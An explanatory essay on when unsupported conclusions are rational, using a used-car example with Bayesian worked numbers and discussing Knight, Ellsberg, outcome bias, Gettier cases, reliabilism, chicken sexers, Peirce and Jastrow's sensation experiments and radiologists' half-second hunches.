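# Intuitive leaps, lucky guesses and gambles: when an unsupported conclusion is rational

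## What are an intuitive leap, a lucky guess and a gamble?

An intuitive leap is a conclusion that someone reaches without conscious step-by-step inference and that goes beyond the reasons they can state. A lucky guess is a correct answer from a process that could easily have given a wrong one. A gamble is a choice, rather than a conclusion, made by someone who does not know how it will turn out. People mix these up in everyday speech because all three involve going beyond the evidence. Epistemologists (philosophers who study knowledge and justified belief), decision theorists and psychologists of judgement all work on parts of the subject.

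The psychologist Jerome Bruner described the intuitive leap in 1960, in a passage that *Two Modes of Thought* reproduces. An analytic thinker goes one step at a time and can usually report the steps. An intuitive thinker reaches an answer, "which may be right or wrong", with little idea of how they reached it. Bruner thought American schools had too little intuitive thinking, and Time's *Education: The New Learning* quotes his praise for "the courageous leap to a tentative conclusion". On his account, "intuitive" describes how someone reached an answer, not whether the answer is any good.

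Philosophers often use the word "intuition" more narrowly. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuition* (2012), an intuition is a state in which a claim simply seems true when one considers it, such as the claim that no square has five sides. The entry distinguishes this from the expert judgements that psychologists study, such as a neonatal nurse's sense that a baby has sepsis or a firefighter's sense of where a fire will go. The main concern here is leaps like the nurse's, since they are about particular matters of fact and events can prove them wrong.

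### Three ways of lacking support

Suppose three people look over the same used car, and each predicts it will break down within three months. The first is a mechanic who has listened to the engine and doesn't like how it sounds, but can't say what she hears. The second tossed a coin, with heads meaning a breakdown. The third knows nothing about cars but feels sure. None of them can give a reason for the prediction, yet all three will be right if the car breaks down in week five.

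The word "unsupported" could describe all three predictions, and it covers at least three situations. A person may have no evidence at all for the conclusion. The coin has no connection with the engine, and we will assume that the novice's feeling has none either. Or a person may have tacit evidence, as the mechanic does, which is information that affects their judgement although they cannot report it. Finally, a person may have real evidence, perhaps easy to state, that falls short of proof. An overdue service is a reason to expect trouble, but plenty of cars with overdue services run for years.

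The last two can occur together, as when what the mechanic hears is both hard to put into words and inconclusive. People who complain about "unsupported" conclusions often switch between these senses of the word, and so treat someone who cannot explain her conclusion as though she had no evidence for it.

The economist Frank Knight argued in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921) that most practical judgement is closer to the mechanic's than people like to admit. He compared deciding what to expect with trying to recall a forgotten name: the mind wanders for a while, then the answer comes, and we can say very little about how. He supposed that we infer "largely from our experience of the past as a whole", much as we judge a distance by eye. This is a plausible picture of tacit evidence, though Knight based it on reflection about ordinary experience, not on experiments. It also fits the novice's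 experience rather well, because an answer with nothing behind it can come to mind in the same way as one drawn from long experience.

### Putting numbers on the three buyers

The buyers differ in how their predictions relate to the cars, and we can use probability to describe this difference exactly. A credence is a degree of confidence in a claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, someone who is 80% confident of something has a credence of 0.8 in it. The prior is the credence someone has before getting a piece of evidence, and the posterior is their credence afterwards. If all anyone knows is that 20 in every 100 cars of this age and type break down within three months, 0.2 is a sensible prior for this car breaking down in that time.

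The likelihood ratio measures how strongly evidence favours a claim. It is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose records show that the mechanic predicts a breakdown for 80% of the cars that go on to break down and for 10% of the cars that don't. Her prediction of a breakdown then has a likelihood ratio of 8.

Bayes' rule combines the prior with the likelihood ratio. It is simplest in terms of odds, where the odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false:

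posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A prior of 0.2 means odds of 0.2/0.8, or 1 to 4. Multiply by 8 and the odds become 2 to 1, which is a posterior of about 0.67. Counting cars gives the same answer. Out of 100 cars, the mechanic predicts a breakdown for 16 of the 20 that fail and for 8 of the 80 that keep running, so she is right about 16 of the 24 she picks out. With invented records for the other two buyers, the comparison looks like this:

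| Buyer | Breakdowns predicted among the 20 cars that fail | Breakdowns predicted among the 80 that run | Likelihood ratio | Posterior after "it will break down" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanic | 16 | 8 | 8 | 0.67 |
| Coin-tosser | 10 | 40 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Novice | 12 | 48 | 1 | 0.20 |

A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, so what the coin-tosser says should not change a listener's mind. Neither should the novice's certainty, since he condemns sound cars as readily as bad ones. The mechanic's prediction should shift the odds a good deal. A listener can calculate how much without knowing what the mechanic heard, using only how often she makes the prediction when it is true and how often she makes it when it is false. Tacit evidence can therefore, in principle, count for as much as evidence that someone can write down, although records of these rates are often missing.

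Strong evidence can still leave a claim improbable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives the example of a randomly chosen American alive at the start of 2000, who had a just under 0.9% chance of dying that year. Learning that the person was 75 or older has a likelihood ratio of about 10 in favour of death, but it raises the probability only to 8.2%. An intuitive leap can therefore have good evidence behind it and still be unlikely to be true.

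Calibration is how closely a person's stated confidence matches the share of claims that prove true at that confidence. About 70% of the claims to which a well-calibrated person gives a credence of 0.7 are true. If the novice gives 0.95 to each of the 60 breakdowns he predicts, and 12 happen, he is very badly calibrated. The coin-tosser could be perfectly calibrated by ignoring the coin and answering 0.2 every time. But his answers wouldn't help us tell which cars are more likely to break down, so we want more than calibration from a judge.

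The expected value of a choice takes account of what is at stake by averaging the values of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Suppose the car is worth $4,000 to a buyer if it keeps running and $1,500 if it breaks down. At a credence of 0.2 in a breakdown, its expected value is 0.8 × $4,000 + 0.2 × $1,500, or $3,500, so buying it for $3,000 gains $500 on average. At the mechanic's credence of 0.67, the expected value falls to about $2,333, and the same purchase loses about $667 on average.

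### Known odds, unknown odds and two kinds of gamble

All of this assumed that somebody knows how often such cars break down. Knight built his book on the difference between cases where the chances can be known and cases where they can't. He used "risk" for chances that one can measure, either by calculation, as with a fair die, or from statistics, as with house fires. He called the rest "uncertainty". A champagne maker who loses a steady share of bottles to bursting faces only a risk, and can treat the losses as one more cost. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge the factory faces uncertainty, because there are too few similar cases to count.

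People in the manufacturer's position still feel more or less confident, and Knight did not think this was foolish. He noticed that they judge both what will happen and how far to trust that estimate. He also saw that when nobody can find similar factories to compare, one can sometimes partly solve the problem by checking how the same person's past judgements turned out. This is how the mechanic got her likelihood ratio.

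Uncertainty may differ in kind from risk, or it may be a credence with less evidence behind it. On the view that the philosopher Frank Ramsey and the statistician Leonard Savage developed, a person's bets reveal credences even where no statistics exist, provided the bets are consistent with one another. The economist Daniel Ellsberg (1961) tested this view in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* with two urns. One holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportion, and the other holds 50 of each. You win $100 if you draw the colour you bet on. Most people he asked did not care which colour they bet on within either urn, but they preferred to draw from the urn with the known mixture, whichever colour they were betting on.

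No set of credences fits that pattern. If people prefer to bet on red from the known urn because they think red is more probable there, and the same goes for black, then their credences in red and black from the unknown urn must add up to less than 1, even though one of the two is certain to come up. One response, which Ellsberg attributes to the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, is that people need more practice with Savage's rules. Ellsberg himself thought that many reasonable people would break the rules even after reflection, and that a theory of choice should make room for them. His evidence was informal, gathered under what he called "absolutely nonexperimental conditions". The preference does at least show that, when money is involved, many people treat a credence of 0.5 based on a count differently from one based on ignorance.

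In the broad sense of "gamble", anyone who accepts a chance of loss is gambling. Ellsberg writes of "gambles, or 'actions'", treating the two as the same thing, which they nearly are in decision theory. The word also has a narrower sense, which is accepting that chance at bad or unknown odds, and this sense implies some criticism. Knight, following Adam Smith, observed that people will readily stake a little to win a lot even when the odds are much worse than the prize justifies. An example is paying $10 for a ticket with a 1 in 100 chance of winning $500, which has an expected value of $5.

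Buying the used car for $3,000 at a credence of 0.2 is a gamble only in the broad sense, while paying $3,800 would also be one in the narrow sense. If the car were a rare import with no repair history, the buyer wouldn't know whether the odds were good or bad. Whether "it was a gamble" is a criticism therefore depends on the odds.

### Good decisions and good outcomes

The coin-tosser gets heads, concludes that the car will break down and declines to buy it for $3,000. Given what he knew, buying it would have gained him $500 on average, so he decided badly. The car then breaks down, so he has saved $1,500 and would probably think he had decided well.

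Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, tested whether people judge others' decisions separately from how they turn out. They gave 20 students a series of medical decisions to rate from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one, a 55-year-old man has heart pain that has stopped him working. A bypass would relieve it and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician goes ahead. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. They had all the relevant information that the physician had, so they learned nothing new about the quality of the choice from his death.

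Twenty students is a small sample, but a larger study found the same effect. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people online, showing each person only one ending. The decision's average rating was 1.78 after success and 0.68 after failure. Most participants thought the outcome should count, but even the 44 who said it should not gave higher ratings after success, averaging 1.71 against 0.96.

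That majority is partly right. Baron and Hershey point out that an outcome is fair evidence of how good a decision was when we don't know what the decision-maker knew. If all we hear is that a bridge fell down, it is reasonable to suspect the engineers. We can also learn about unknown odds from outcomes. We learn something about a strange deck by drawing cards from it, but we learn nothing new by drawing from an ordinary deck and replacing the card each time. So one breakdown does little to vindicate the mechanic and nothing to vindicate the coin-tosser, though we would learn a lot about the mechanic from a long run of her predictions. A good outcome can be evidence of a good decision but not proof, because bad decisions sometimes turn out well too.

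### What to think and what to do

Asking whether a leap was rational can mean several things. The statistician Richard Royall separated three questions: what the data are evidence for, what to believe, and how to act. The blog post *Breaking the (Royall) Law! (of likelihood) (C)* (2014) says that this sounds sensible "at first", but expresses caution about how neatly it seems to settle old disputes. The split is still useful here. Royall's question about evidence concerns the likelihood ratio, which is one ingredient of a credence. His question about belief needs dividing into what credence is rational and whether to believe the claim outright, in the all-or-nothing way people believe that they are alive. Whether to act on the claim is a further question.

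The answers can differ. Given her record, the mechanic's rational credence in a breakdown is about 0.67. It is much less clear whether she is entitled to believe outright that the car will break down, and Bayes' rule does not settle it. Many Bayesians treat outright belief as a secondary issue, and the philosopher Richard Jeffrey argued for doing without it (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). What she should do depends on the price. At $3,000 she should not buy the car. At $2,000 she would gain about $333 on average, so she should buy it if she can afford the loss, even though she thinks it will probably break down.

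## What separates a lucky guess from knowledge?

If the car breaks down, hardly anyone would say that the coin-tosser knew it would, but people might well disagree about whether the mechanic knew.

Plato raised the problem in the *Meno*. Socrates remarks that a man with the right opinion about the road to Larissa, who has never travelled it, will lead others there just as well as a man who knows the way. He says people still prize knowledge more because true opinions are like the statues of Daedalus, which in legend ran away unless someone tied them down. A person ties down a true opinion, and so turns it into knowledge, by working out why it is true. By that standard the mechanic doesn't know that the car will break down, since she can't say what is wrong with it. But her opinion is still fairly stable, because she would hear the same noise tomorrow, while the coin-tosser would change his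 mind half the time if he tossed again.

In *Epistemic Intuitions*, Nagel (2007) retells another of Plato's stories, from the *Theaetetus*. A lawyer has an innocent client and very little evidence, so he charms the jury instead of informing them. The jurors correctly come to believe that the client is innocent, but Theaetetus readily agrees that they do not know it. The charm would presumably have worked as well for a guilty client, which is roughly the idea behind modern accounts of luck.

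### How easily the belief could have been false

A belief backed by good reasons can still be true by luck. In 1963 the philosopher Edmund Gettier described a job applicant, Smith, who has excellent evidence that his rival Jones will get the job and has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that whoever gets the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith gets the job himself, and he happens to have ten coins in his own pocket. His belief is true and he has good grounds for it, yet most readers feel that he didn't know it.

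The philosopher Duncan Pritchard explains such cases by arguing that knowledge requires safety. A belief is safe if it is true and the person could not easily have formed it on the same basis and been wrong. To check this, we imagine situations slightly different from the actual one, which philosophers call nearby possible worlds, and ask whether the person would still have been right. In some of these, Smith has nine coins in his pocket and his belief is false, so his actual belief is unsafe and, on Pritchard's view, is not knowledge.

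Whether the mechanic passes this test depends on what causes the noise she dislikes. Suppose it comes from a worn bearing, which seizes in week five. If things had gone slightly differently, both the noise and the breakdown would still have occurred, so her belief is safe. Now suppose the noise comes from a harmless loose heat shield, and the car fails because of an unrelated gearbox fault. She would have condemned the car just as firmly if the gearbox had been sound. In this second case she was lucky, although her record and her feelings are the same in both.

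Here, a belief could "easily" have been false if a small change in events would have made it false, however improbable that change was. Someone who holds one of a million lottery tickets and believes it will lose is almost certain to be right. But the ticket would have won if a few balls had dropped differently, so Pritchard counts the belief as unsafe. If he is right, a judge with a superb record can still lack knowledge on a particular day. *Lotteries, Possible Worlds, and Probability* (2022) argues against him that thinking in terms of possible worlds has no advantage over considering how probable the evidence makes a belief.

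Safety works less well for facts that could not easily have been different. In *Epistemic luck*, Schwarz objects that any true belief about such a fact is automatically safe. Suppose someone tosses a coin to decide whether 1,009 is prime, with heads meaning yes, and it lands heads. He is guessing, but his belief could not have been false, because 1,009 is prime and no small change in the world would alter that. The coin-tosser's belief about the car raises the same difficulty if the bearing was certain to go. One repair is to consider every answer the method might easily have given, not only the one it gave. In the prime example, the coin might easily have landed tails, and then he would have believed something false. This repair seems right, and it is a reason to define a lucky guess by the process behind it rather than by the particular belief.

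Some luck is harmless. The mechanic may have been lucky to walk past while the engine was running, but what she heard is just as good as evidence. Pritchard calls the harmful kind, where the belief is true by luck, "veritic" luck. Pritchard's *Epistemic Luck* (2005) argues that there is also "reflective" luck, which safety does not address. A belief is reflectively lucky if its truth is a matter of luck given only what the believer can find out by reflection. The mechanic's belief about the worn bearing is not veritically lucky. But if she has never checked how often she is right, then for all she can tell by reflection, her dislike of the noise is as baseless as the novice's confidence. Philosophers who disagree about tacit evidence largely disagree about whether reflective luck matters.

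### Right answers that feel like guesses

*Knowing That P Without Believing That P* (Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel, 2011) retells a 1966 example from the philosopher Colin Radford. Jean, a student, is quite certain that he knows no English history. When someone quizzes him on dates, he feels that he is guessing, but he gets many of them right, including 1603 for the death of Queen Elizabeth. He is surprised, and concludes that he knew some history after all. Radford agreed, and thought Jean had known the date without believing it. David Armstrong replied that the case was too unclear to test a theory on, and Radford answered that "perhaps it is a clear case".

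Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel tested a version of the case on students in Wisconsin. Their examinee, Kate, has gone over the date many times and recited it to a friend a few hours earlier. She panics when the teacher announces that one minute is left, decides she will just have to guess, and writes "1603". Of thirty people asked whether Kate knew the date, 87% said yes, but of another thirty asked whether she believed it, only 37% said yes. The story emphasizes Kate's studying, and some people who said she knew the date may have meant only that it was stored in her memory. Still, if her answer did come from memory, it was not a lucky guess, even though it felt like one to her.

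Patients with blindsight have damage to the visual cortex and report seeing nothing in part of their visual field. When experimenters make them guess what is there, some do far better than chance. Berghofer (2024), in *Successful Intuition vs. Intellectual Hallucination*, quotes a figure of up to 80–90% correct. The patients' impression that they are guessing is therefore a poor guide to whether they were lucky. It takes statistics to determine how long a run of right answers has to be before chance is a poor explanation.

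### What chicken sexers can and cannot say

Epistemologists' favourite example of knowledge without reasons is chick sexing. Egg hatcheries want to separate male chicks from females within hours of hatching, long before the birds look different. A professional sexer glances at each chick's rear opening for about half a second and sorts around 1,000 chicks an hour with over 98% accuracy. Hatcheries had a financial reason to keep careful count. In the 1960s, one paid sexers a cent for each correct chick and charged them 35 cents for each mistake.

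According to Horsey's *The art of chicken sexing* (2002), expert chicken sexers say they often have no idea how they decide. One told a colleague, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel". Philosophers took an interest because this looks like knowledge that the knower can't justify.

Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, tried to find out what the experts were seeing. They interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years, and asked him to circle the important area in 18 photographs. He circled a bump about the size of a pinhead, which sexers call the bead. Biederman and Shiffrar noticed that it bulges in males and is flat or concave in females. They put this on an instruction sheet that took about a minute to read. The sheet explained where to look and compared the male's bead to a ball or a watermelon.

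People with no experience of chick sexing got 60.5% of the photographs right before reading an instruction sheet and 84% afterwards. A comparison group who tried twice without instruction went from 59.0% to 54.1%. The two groups came from different universities and were not randomly assigned, but they started almost level. Five professionals, with an average of 24 years' experience, scored 72% on the same pictures. After the instruction, the novices also tended to struggle with the same pictures as the professionals. The picture-by-picture correlation between the novices' and professionals' scores rose from 0.21 to 0.82.

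Biederman and Shiffrar doubt that their novices could match professional chicken sexers on the job. The photographs showed mostly rare and difficult types, and the professionals disliked working from pictures, since they can press on a live chick and watch the bead change shape. The professionals reckoned that sexers need about two and a half months to reach 95% accuracy and over three years to reach their best, with much of the later time spent on very rare types. Biederman and Shiffrar suspect that sexers recognise some of those types individually, because the simple contrast in shape is not apparent in them.

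Even so, a good part of the skill can be written on a sheet of paper, so the claim that nobody can state it is largely wrong. Some of the sexers already described males as "round" and females as "pointy", although none of those interviewed remembered seeing simple diagrams like these in training. A sexer who cannot explain a particular verdict may well be relying on something that another person could describe. Horsey thinks this is the normal situation, and compares it to reading. People who have to say quickly whether a word names a flower will often accept "rows", because it sounds like "rose". They must be turning letters into sounds, though it feels to them as if they take in the whole word at a glance.

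How much of a judgement people can put into words probably varies by field. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, studied 317 million human preferences about texts, such as which papers won prizes and which jokes got votes. They compared AI models that predicted these preferences from scores on stated criteria with models that could also learn from the texts. By their estimate, stated criteria capture at least 85% of the shared preference in coding, mathematics, law and journalism, but between 61% and 85% in humour, fiction and peer review. They do not claim that all the rest is tacit knowledge.

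### Reliable processes and accessible reasons

If sexers know the sex of a chick without being able to say how, a natural explanation is that they are usually right. The philosopher Alvin Goldman developed this idea into a theory in 1979. According to his theory, now called reliabilism, a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to yield true beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) lists "mere hunch or guesswork" and wishful thinking as processes that often lead to error, and contrasts them with ordinary perception and good reasoning. Goldman set no exact threshold, but the share of true beliefs must presumably be well above half.

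The coin-tosser and the novice fail this test badly because only one in five of the breakdowns they predict happens. The chick sexer passes without needing to know how the process works.

Internalists object to that last feature. They hold that whether a belief is justified depends on the believer's own mental life, and usually on reasons the believer could find by reflection. Laurence BonJour gave the best-known counterexample to reliabilism in 1980, and *Reliabilism and its Rivals* (Beddor, 2026) sets it out. Norman is a perfectly reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence for or against the existence of such a power. One day he has a hunch that the President is in New York, and he believes it. BonJour argues that Norman is irrational whether or not he believes he is clairvoyant. If he does, he has no reason for that belief. If he doesn't, then as far as he can tell he has no way of knowing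 where the President is, and he ought to dismiss the thought as "an unfounded hunch".

In a similar case, Keith Lehrer's Truetemp (1990), a surgeon secretly implants an accurate thermometer in a patient, connected to a device that puts thoughts about the temperature into the patient's head. The patient finds himself thinking that it is exactly 74.5 degrees outside and believes it without checking. He is right, and the process is extremely reliable, but Lehrer denies that he is justified.

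One of Goldman's replies, as Nagel explains, was that we judge such cases by comparing them with a mental list of good and bad ways of forming beliefs. Psychic powers are listed as bad because they don't work in the real world, and they stay listed as bad even when we are told that Norman's do work. This may well explain our judgment about Norman, but it doesn't help much with Truetemp, because hardly anyone has an opinion about implanted thermometers.

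His other reply is that both Norman and Truetemp have evidence against their beliefs. Someone with a reliable clairvoyant power would surely have noticed some sign of it by now, and Truetemp knows that people can't normally feel the temperature to a tenth of a degree. Beddor then imagines Baby Norman, who has the same power as Norman and believes that his father is in the kitchen, but has not had time to notice that signs of clairvoyance are missing. Beddor is inclined to say that the baby's belief is justified, though he accepts that some readers will still feel something is wrong with it. If he is right, adult Norman is at fault because he ignores reasons for doubt, and merely lacking reasons in favour would not have been a fault. Anyone who trusts a hunch on a subject where they have usually been wrong would be at fault for the same reason. But this reply relies on the notion of evidence,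 and reliabilists had hoped to explain justification without it.

Internalists also argue from a different kind of bad luck. Suppose a deceiving demon produces all of a woman's experiences, though her life seems ordinary to her. Perception is thoroughly unreliable in her world, so simple reliabilism implies that she is not justified in believing there is a tree in front of her. But it is hard to see what else she ought to believe. A person can have good reasons even when her faculties are unreliable, and most people think this woman's reasons justify her belief.

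Internalism is awkward to apply to the buyers, however. The mechanic and the novice each have a strong feeling but cannot state a reason for it. Some internalists hold that whenever something seems true to a person, that alone gives them some justification for believing it. On this view, the novice has some justification as well as the mechanic. Berghofer, a stricter internalist, argues that a bare push towards a belief, such as a blindsight patient might have, does not directly justify it, however reliable the push. That would exclude the novice's feeling, but it seems to exclude the mechanic's inexplicable dislike of the noise too.

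The mechanic can get round this by looking up her record. Berghofer allows that someone who knows such impressions are reliable may be able to infer that they are true. After checking, the mechanic can say that when an engine sounds like this to her, the car fails two times in three. That is a reason to expect a breakdown, even though it doesn't describe what she hears. Norman could do the same by writing down his hunches and checking them against the newspapers. Reliabilists and internalists therefore disagree most about people who have never checked, and both can advise those people to check.

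In *Judgment and Agency* (2015), Ernest Sosa argues that some guesses can count as knowledge. He compares a belief to an archer's shot. A skilful shot can still hit the target by luck, as when one gust blows the arrow off course and another blows it back. Sosa calls a shot "apt" if it hits because of the archer's skill. He then describes taking an eye test in which the letters get so small that, past a certain line, he loses confidence and thinks he is guessing. Suppose that his answers at that line are nevertheless always right. They are right because his eyesight is good, and Sosa thinks that he therefore knows the letters in a basic sense. For fuller knowledge, he would also need to be competent at judging when his answers are likely to be right.

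This account fits Kate's case if her memory supplied the date. It also distinguishes the two versions of the mechanic's story, since her prediction is right because of her skill when the bearing seizes but not when the gearbox fails. The coin-tosser has no relevant skill in any version. On Sosa's view, then, an answer can feel like a guess and still be knowledge, but a lucky guess can't be knowledge.

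### Which process counts as the process?

Reliabilism faces the generality problem, which is especially serious for intuitive leaps. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman (1998) describe a man who sees a maple tree through his window on a sunny afternoon. The process behind his belief can be described as perception, as vision, or as seeing a maple in good light. Each description covers a different set of beliefs and so may have a different success rate, and nothing obvious makes one description the right one.

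The mechanic's record shows how much can depend on the choice, once we also count the cars she passes as sound.

| Description of the process | Predictions that come true |
|---|---|
| Judging cars by ear | 88 of 100 |
| Judging by ear that a car will keep running | 72 of 76 (95%) |
| Judging by ear that a car will break down | 16 of 24 (67%) |
| Judging this car, this morning | 1 of 1 |

Her belief that the car will break down looks justified on the first description and is doubtful on the third. The last description makes every true belief perfectly reliable, including the coin-tosser's. A high success rate doesn't guarantee skill either, because someone who said "it will run" about every car would be right 80 times out of 100.

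Some philosophers use psychology to find the right description of the process behind a belief. Jack Lyons (2019) proposes that the process is the procedure the mind actually carries out, together with the conditions that affect it, such as lighting for vision. This rules out silly descriptions like "forming a belief while wearing green socks", but it makes the process very specific. Julien Dutant and Erik Olsson objected that an earlier proposal of this type, by James Beebe, either fails to pick out a single process or picks out one so narrow that being reliable just means being right.

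Olsson suggests describing the process the way ordinary people do, and there is some evidence that they agree on the description. Martin Jönsson (2013) showed people clips of characters reaching various conclusions, and they converged on the same verbs for how the characters had done it. Their estimates of each process's reliability also correlated with their judgements about whether the belief was justified. Olsson's suggestion is less helpful with the mechanic, since people could naturally say either that she heard something wrong with the engine or that she had a hunch, and hearing and hunches have very different reputations for reliability.

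Other philosophers reply that everyone has the generality problem. Juan Comesaña (2006) points out that internalists also need to say what a belief is based on, and he argues that doing so involves something like the same choice. If he is right, the problem is no reason to prefer internalism, but it remains unsolved.

Goldman more recently questioned whether anyone needs to solve it before calling a process reliable. In his example, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Henry watches his friend Geraldine sink more than 80% of her basketball shots. He can conclude that her technique is reliable without being able to describe it in detail. In the same way, a listener can trust the mechanic's ear because of her record. But if the next car is electric, the listener has to decide, without help from that record, whether she is still using the same process.

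## Can tests tell an informed guess from luck?

One right answer seldom shows whether a guess was informed, because luck and tacit evidence can both produce it. A series of answers can show this if someone counts the misses as well as the hits and compares the hits with the number expected by chance. Psychologists have done this since the 1880s in the laboratory, where they can control what evidence the guesser gets. Outside the laboratory, we usually have only a track record, which may be short and may leave out the failures.

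### Choosing when nothing feels different

Many nineteenth-century psychologists thought that two sensations had to differ by a minimum amount before anyone could tell them apart. If so, a person who has to choose between two pressures that differ by less than this should be right only half the time. The philosopher Charles Peirce and his student Joseph Jastrow tested this on themselves in *On Small Differences in Sensation* (1885).

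The subject rested a fingertip against a rubber-covered plate on an adapted post-office scale, which pressed on the finger with a steady force. Behind a screen, a second man either added a small weight and then took it off, or took it off and then put it back. The subject had to say which order he had used, even if he felt no difference. A shuffled pack of red and black cards decided the order each time, so the subject could not work it out from the second man's habits. The small weights changed the load by 0.5% to 6%.

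After each answer he also gave his confidence from 0 to 3. A 3 meant he was as sure as anyone could be about such faint sensations, and a 0 meant that "it seemed nonsensical to answer at all". These are the results for the heavier weights:

| Confidence | Peirce: share right | Jastrow: share right |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97% of 35 answers | 97% of 62 |
| 2 | 90% of 102 | 94% of 196 |
| 1 | 82% of 282 | 84% of 594 |
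| 0 | 62% of 706 | 70% of 1,123 |

The bottom row matters most. Someone who answered 706 times by tossing a coin would expect to be right 353 times, and would have about one chance in a thousand of getting more than 393 right. Peirce was right 436 times. When Jastrow switched to lighter weights, he marked 93% of his answers 0 and still got 67% of those right.

The experiment had only two subjects, and both knew its purpose. Each pack held nearly equal numbers of red and black cards, and Peirce and Jastrow admit in a footnote that Jastrow unconsciously got into the habit of keeping count and answering accordingly. This may have given him some extra hits that had nothing to do with what his finger felt. Peirce and Jastrow don't report the same habit in Peirce, so his 62% is probably the safer figure.

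Many answers that are each right only 62% of the time can be combined into a reliable one. If Peirce had judged the same change 101 times, and his errors were independent, the majority answer would have had a more than 99% chance of being right. Information too faint for a person to notice can therefore still be useful to anyone who collects enough of that person's answers.

### Knowing without knowing that you know

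The psychologist Zoltan Dienes and his colleagues use two criteria to detect unconscious knowledge, which is knowledge people don't know they have. People have such knowledge under the guessing criterion if they beat chance on the answers they call guesses. They have it under the zero-correlation criterion if they are no more confident when right than when wrong.

Peirce and Jastrow meet the guessing criterion but not the zero-correlation criterion, because their confidence rose with their accuracy. These results are consistent, since the two men were aware of only part of what they knew.

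Neither criterion tests whether people can give reasons. A chick sexer who is confident when she is right and hesitant when she is wrong meets neither criterion, even if she has no idea what she saw. Dienes therefore distinguishes knowing that this chick is male from knowing which features distinguish male chicks, and a person may be aware of having the first kind of knowledge but not the second. The mechanic is in the same position if she trusts her ear. Our definition of tacit evidence covers both the mechanic's case and Peirce's.

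The guessing criterion depends on what people mean by "guess". Some people call anything short of certainty a guess, so they seem to have unconscious knowledge when they are only being modest. Peirce and Jastrow's wording was strict enough to avoid most of this problem.

The psychologist David Shanks raised a subtler problem, which Dienes discusses in the talk *When does selecting out conscious trials create regression to the mean?* People's reports of their own confidence are not perfectly accurate. If an experimenter picks out the answers that someone marked as guesses, they will include some where the person did have a noticeable leaning but rated it too low. Suppose that 80 of 100 answers marked as guesses really are guesses and are right half the time, while the other 20 are mislabelled and are right 90% of the time. Then 58 of the 100 are right, which beats chance even though nobody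 has any unconscious knowledge.

Peirce got 82% right when he gave a confidence of 1. For mislabelling to explain why he got 62% right when he gave a confidence of 0, about three in eight of those zeros would have to be mislabelled 1s, with the rest pure guesses. For Jastrow, it would be nearly six in ten. Peirce and Jastrow called their confidence marks "rough", so some mislabelling is likely, but this seems like too much.

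Shanks objects to calling the knowledge unconscious, but that is no reason to attribute the right answers to luck. Someone who beats chance over 706 trials has information from somewhere, whether or not he half-noticed it at the time.

### Half a second with a mammogram

Peirce's task of telling 1,000 grams from 1,015 was artificial, but radiologists often report "hunches" at work after a first glance at a mammogram, according to BWH Bulletin's *Radiologists Detect Breast Cancer in ‘Blink of an Eye’* (2016). In *A half-second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases* (2016), Evans, Haygood and colleagues tested whether these hunches are accurate.

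Forty-nine specialists in breast imaging took part in four experiments. Each mammogram appeared for half a second, and then a blank outline of the breast replaced it. The radiologist clicked on the most likely place for an abnormality and rated the case from 0 (clearly abnormal) to 100 (clearly normal). The cancers were subtle masses and distortions, because a bright white dot would have been too easy to spot.

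Such experiments usually measure success with d′ ("d-prime"), which compares how often people call abnormal images abnormal with how often they call normal ones abnormal. Someone who can't tell the difference scores 0. The radiologists scored 1.14 when they saw both of a woman's breasts, about the same as getting 72% of the abnormal images and 72% of the normal ones right. With unlimited time, radiologists reach about 1.9 in the laboratory, or roughly 83% of each, according to *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse* (Raat, Farr and colleagues, 2021).

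So the hunches are informed, though far from reliable enough for a diagnosis. A judge who gets 72% of each type right has a likelihood ratio of about 2.5. Half the women in the main set of images had cancer, but only around 0.3% of women screened do. For a woman at screening, a positive judgment would raise the probability of cancer from 0.3% to less than 1%.

The radiologists were apparently responding to something other than a lucky glimpse of the tumour. In the first experiment, 21% of their clicks landed on the abnormal area, compared with 18% expected from random clicking, and the difference was not statistically significant. They also did better than chance, with a d′ of about 0.6, when they saw only the healthy breast of a woman who had cancer in the other one. They could still do the task, though less well, with small patches of tissue that did not include the lesion.

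Evans and colleagues checked some explanations that a radiologist might offer. Asymmetry between the breasts can't fully explain the hunches, because the radiologists could still do the task with a single breast. Density doesn't seem to explain them either, because other radiologists' ratings of breast density had almost no correlation with the hunches. The fine detail of the image does matter, since performance barely changed when the experimenters removed the coarse light and dark areas but fell to a d′ of 0.26 when they removed the fine texture. The radiologists seem to have learned how the texture of breast tissue tends to look when cancer is present, even though they can't point to the cancer.

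Researchers disagree about whether a glimpse gives any idea of location. *Exploring the effect of context and expertise on attention* cites an earlier experiment in which breast-screening radiologists could both detect and locate a mass after a quarter of a second. Some of the hunches in these experiments may come from a half-noticed lump, but that could not explain the results with healthy breasts.

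It takes training to have these hunches. Raat and colleagues gave 23 psychology undergraduates a short presentation on how to read mammograms, but the students scored no better than chance overall, even with unlimited time. Radiologists asked to go with their gut feeling, with no time limit, took about five and a half seconds and did not do consistently better than those who had half a second.

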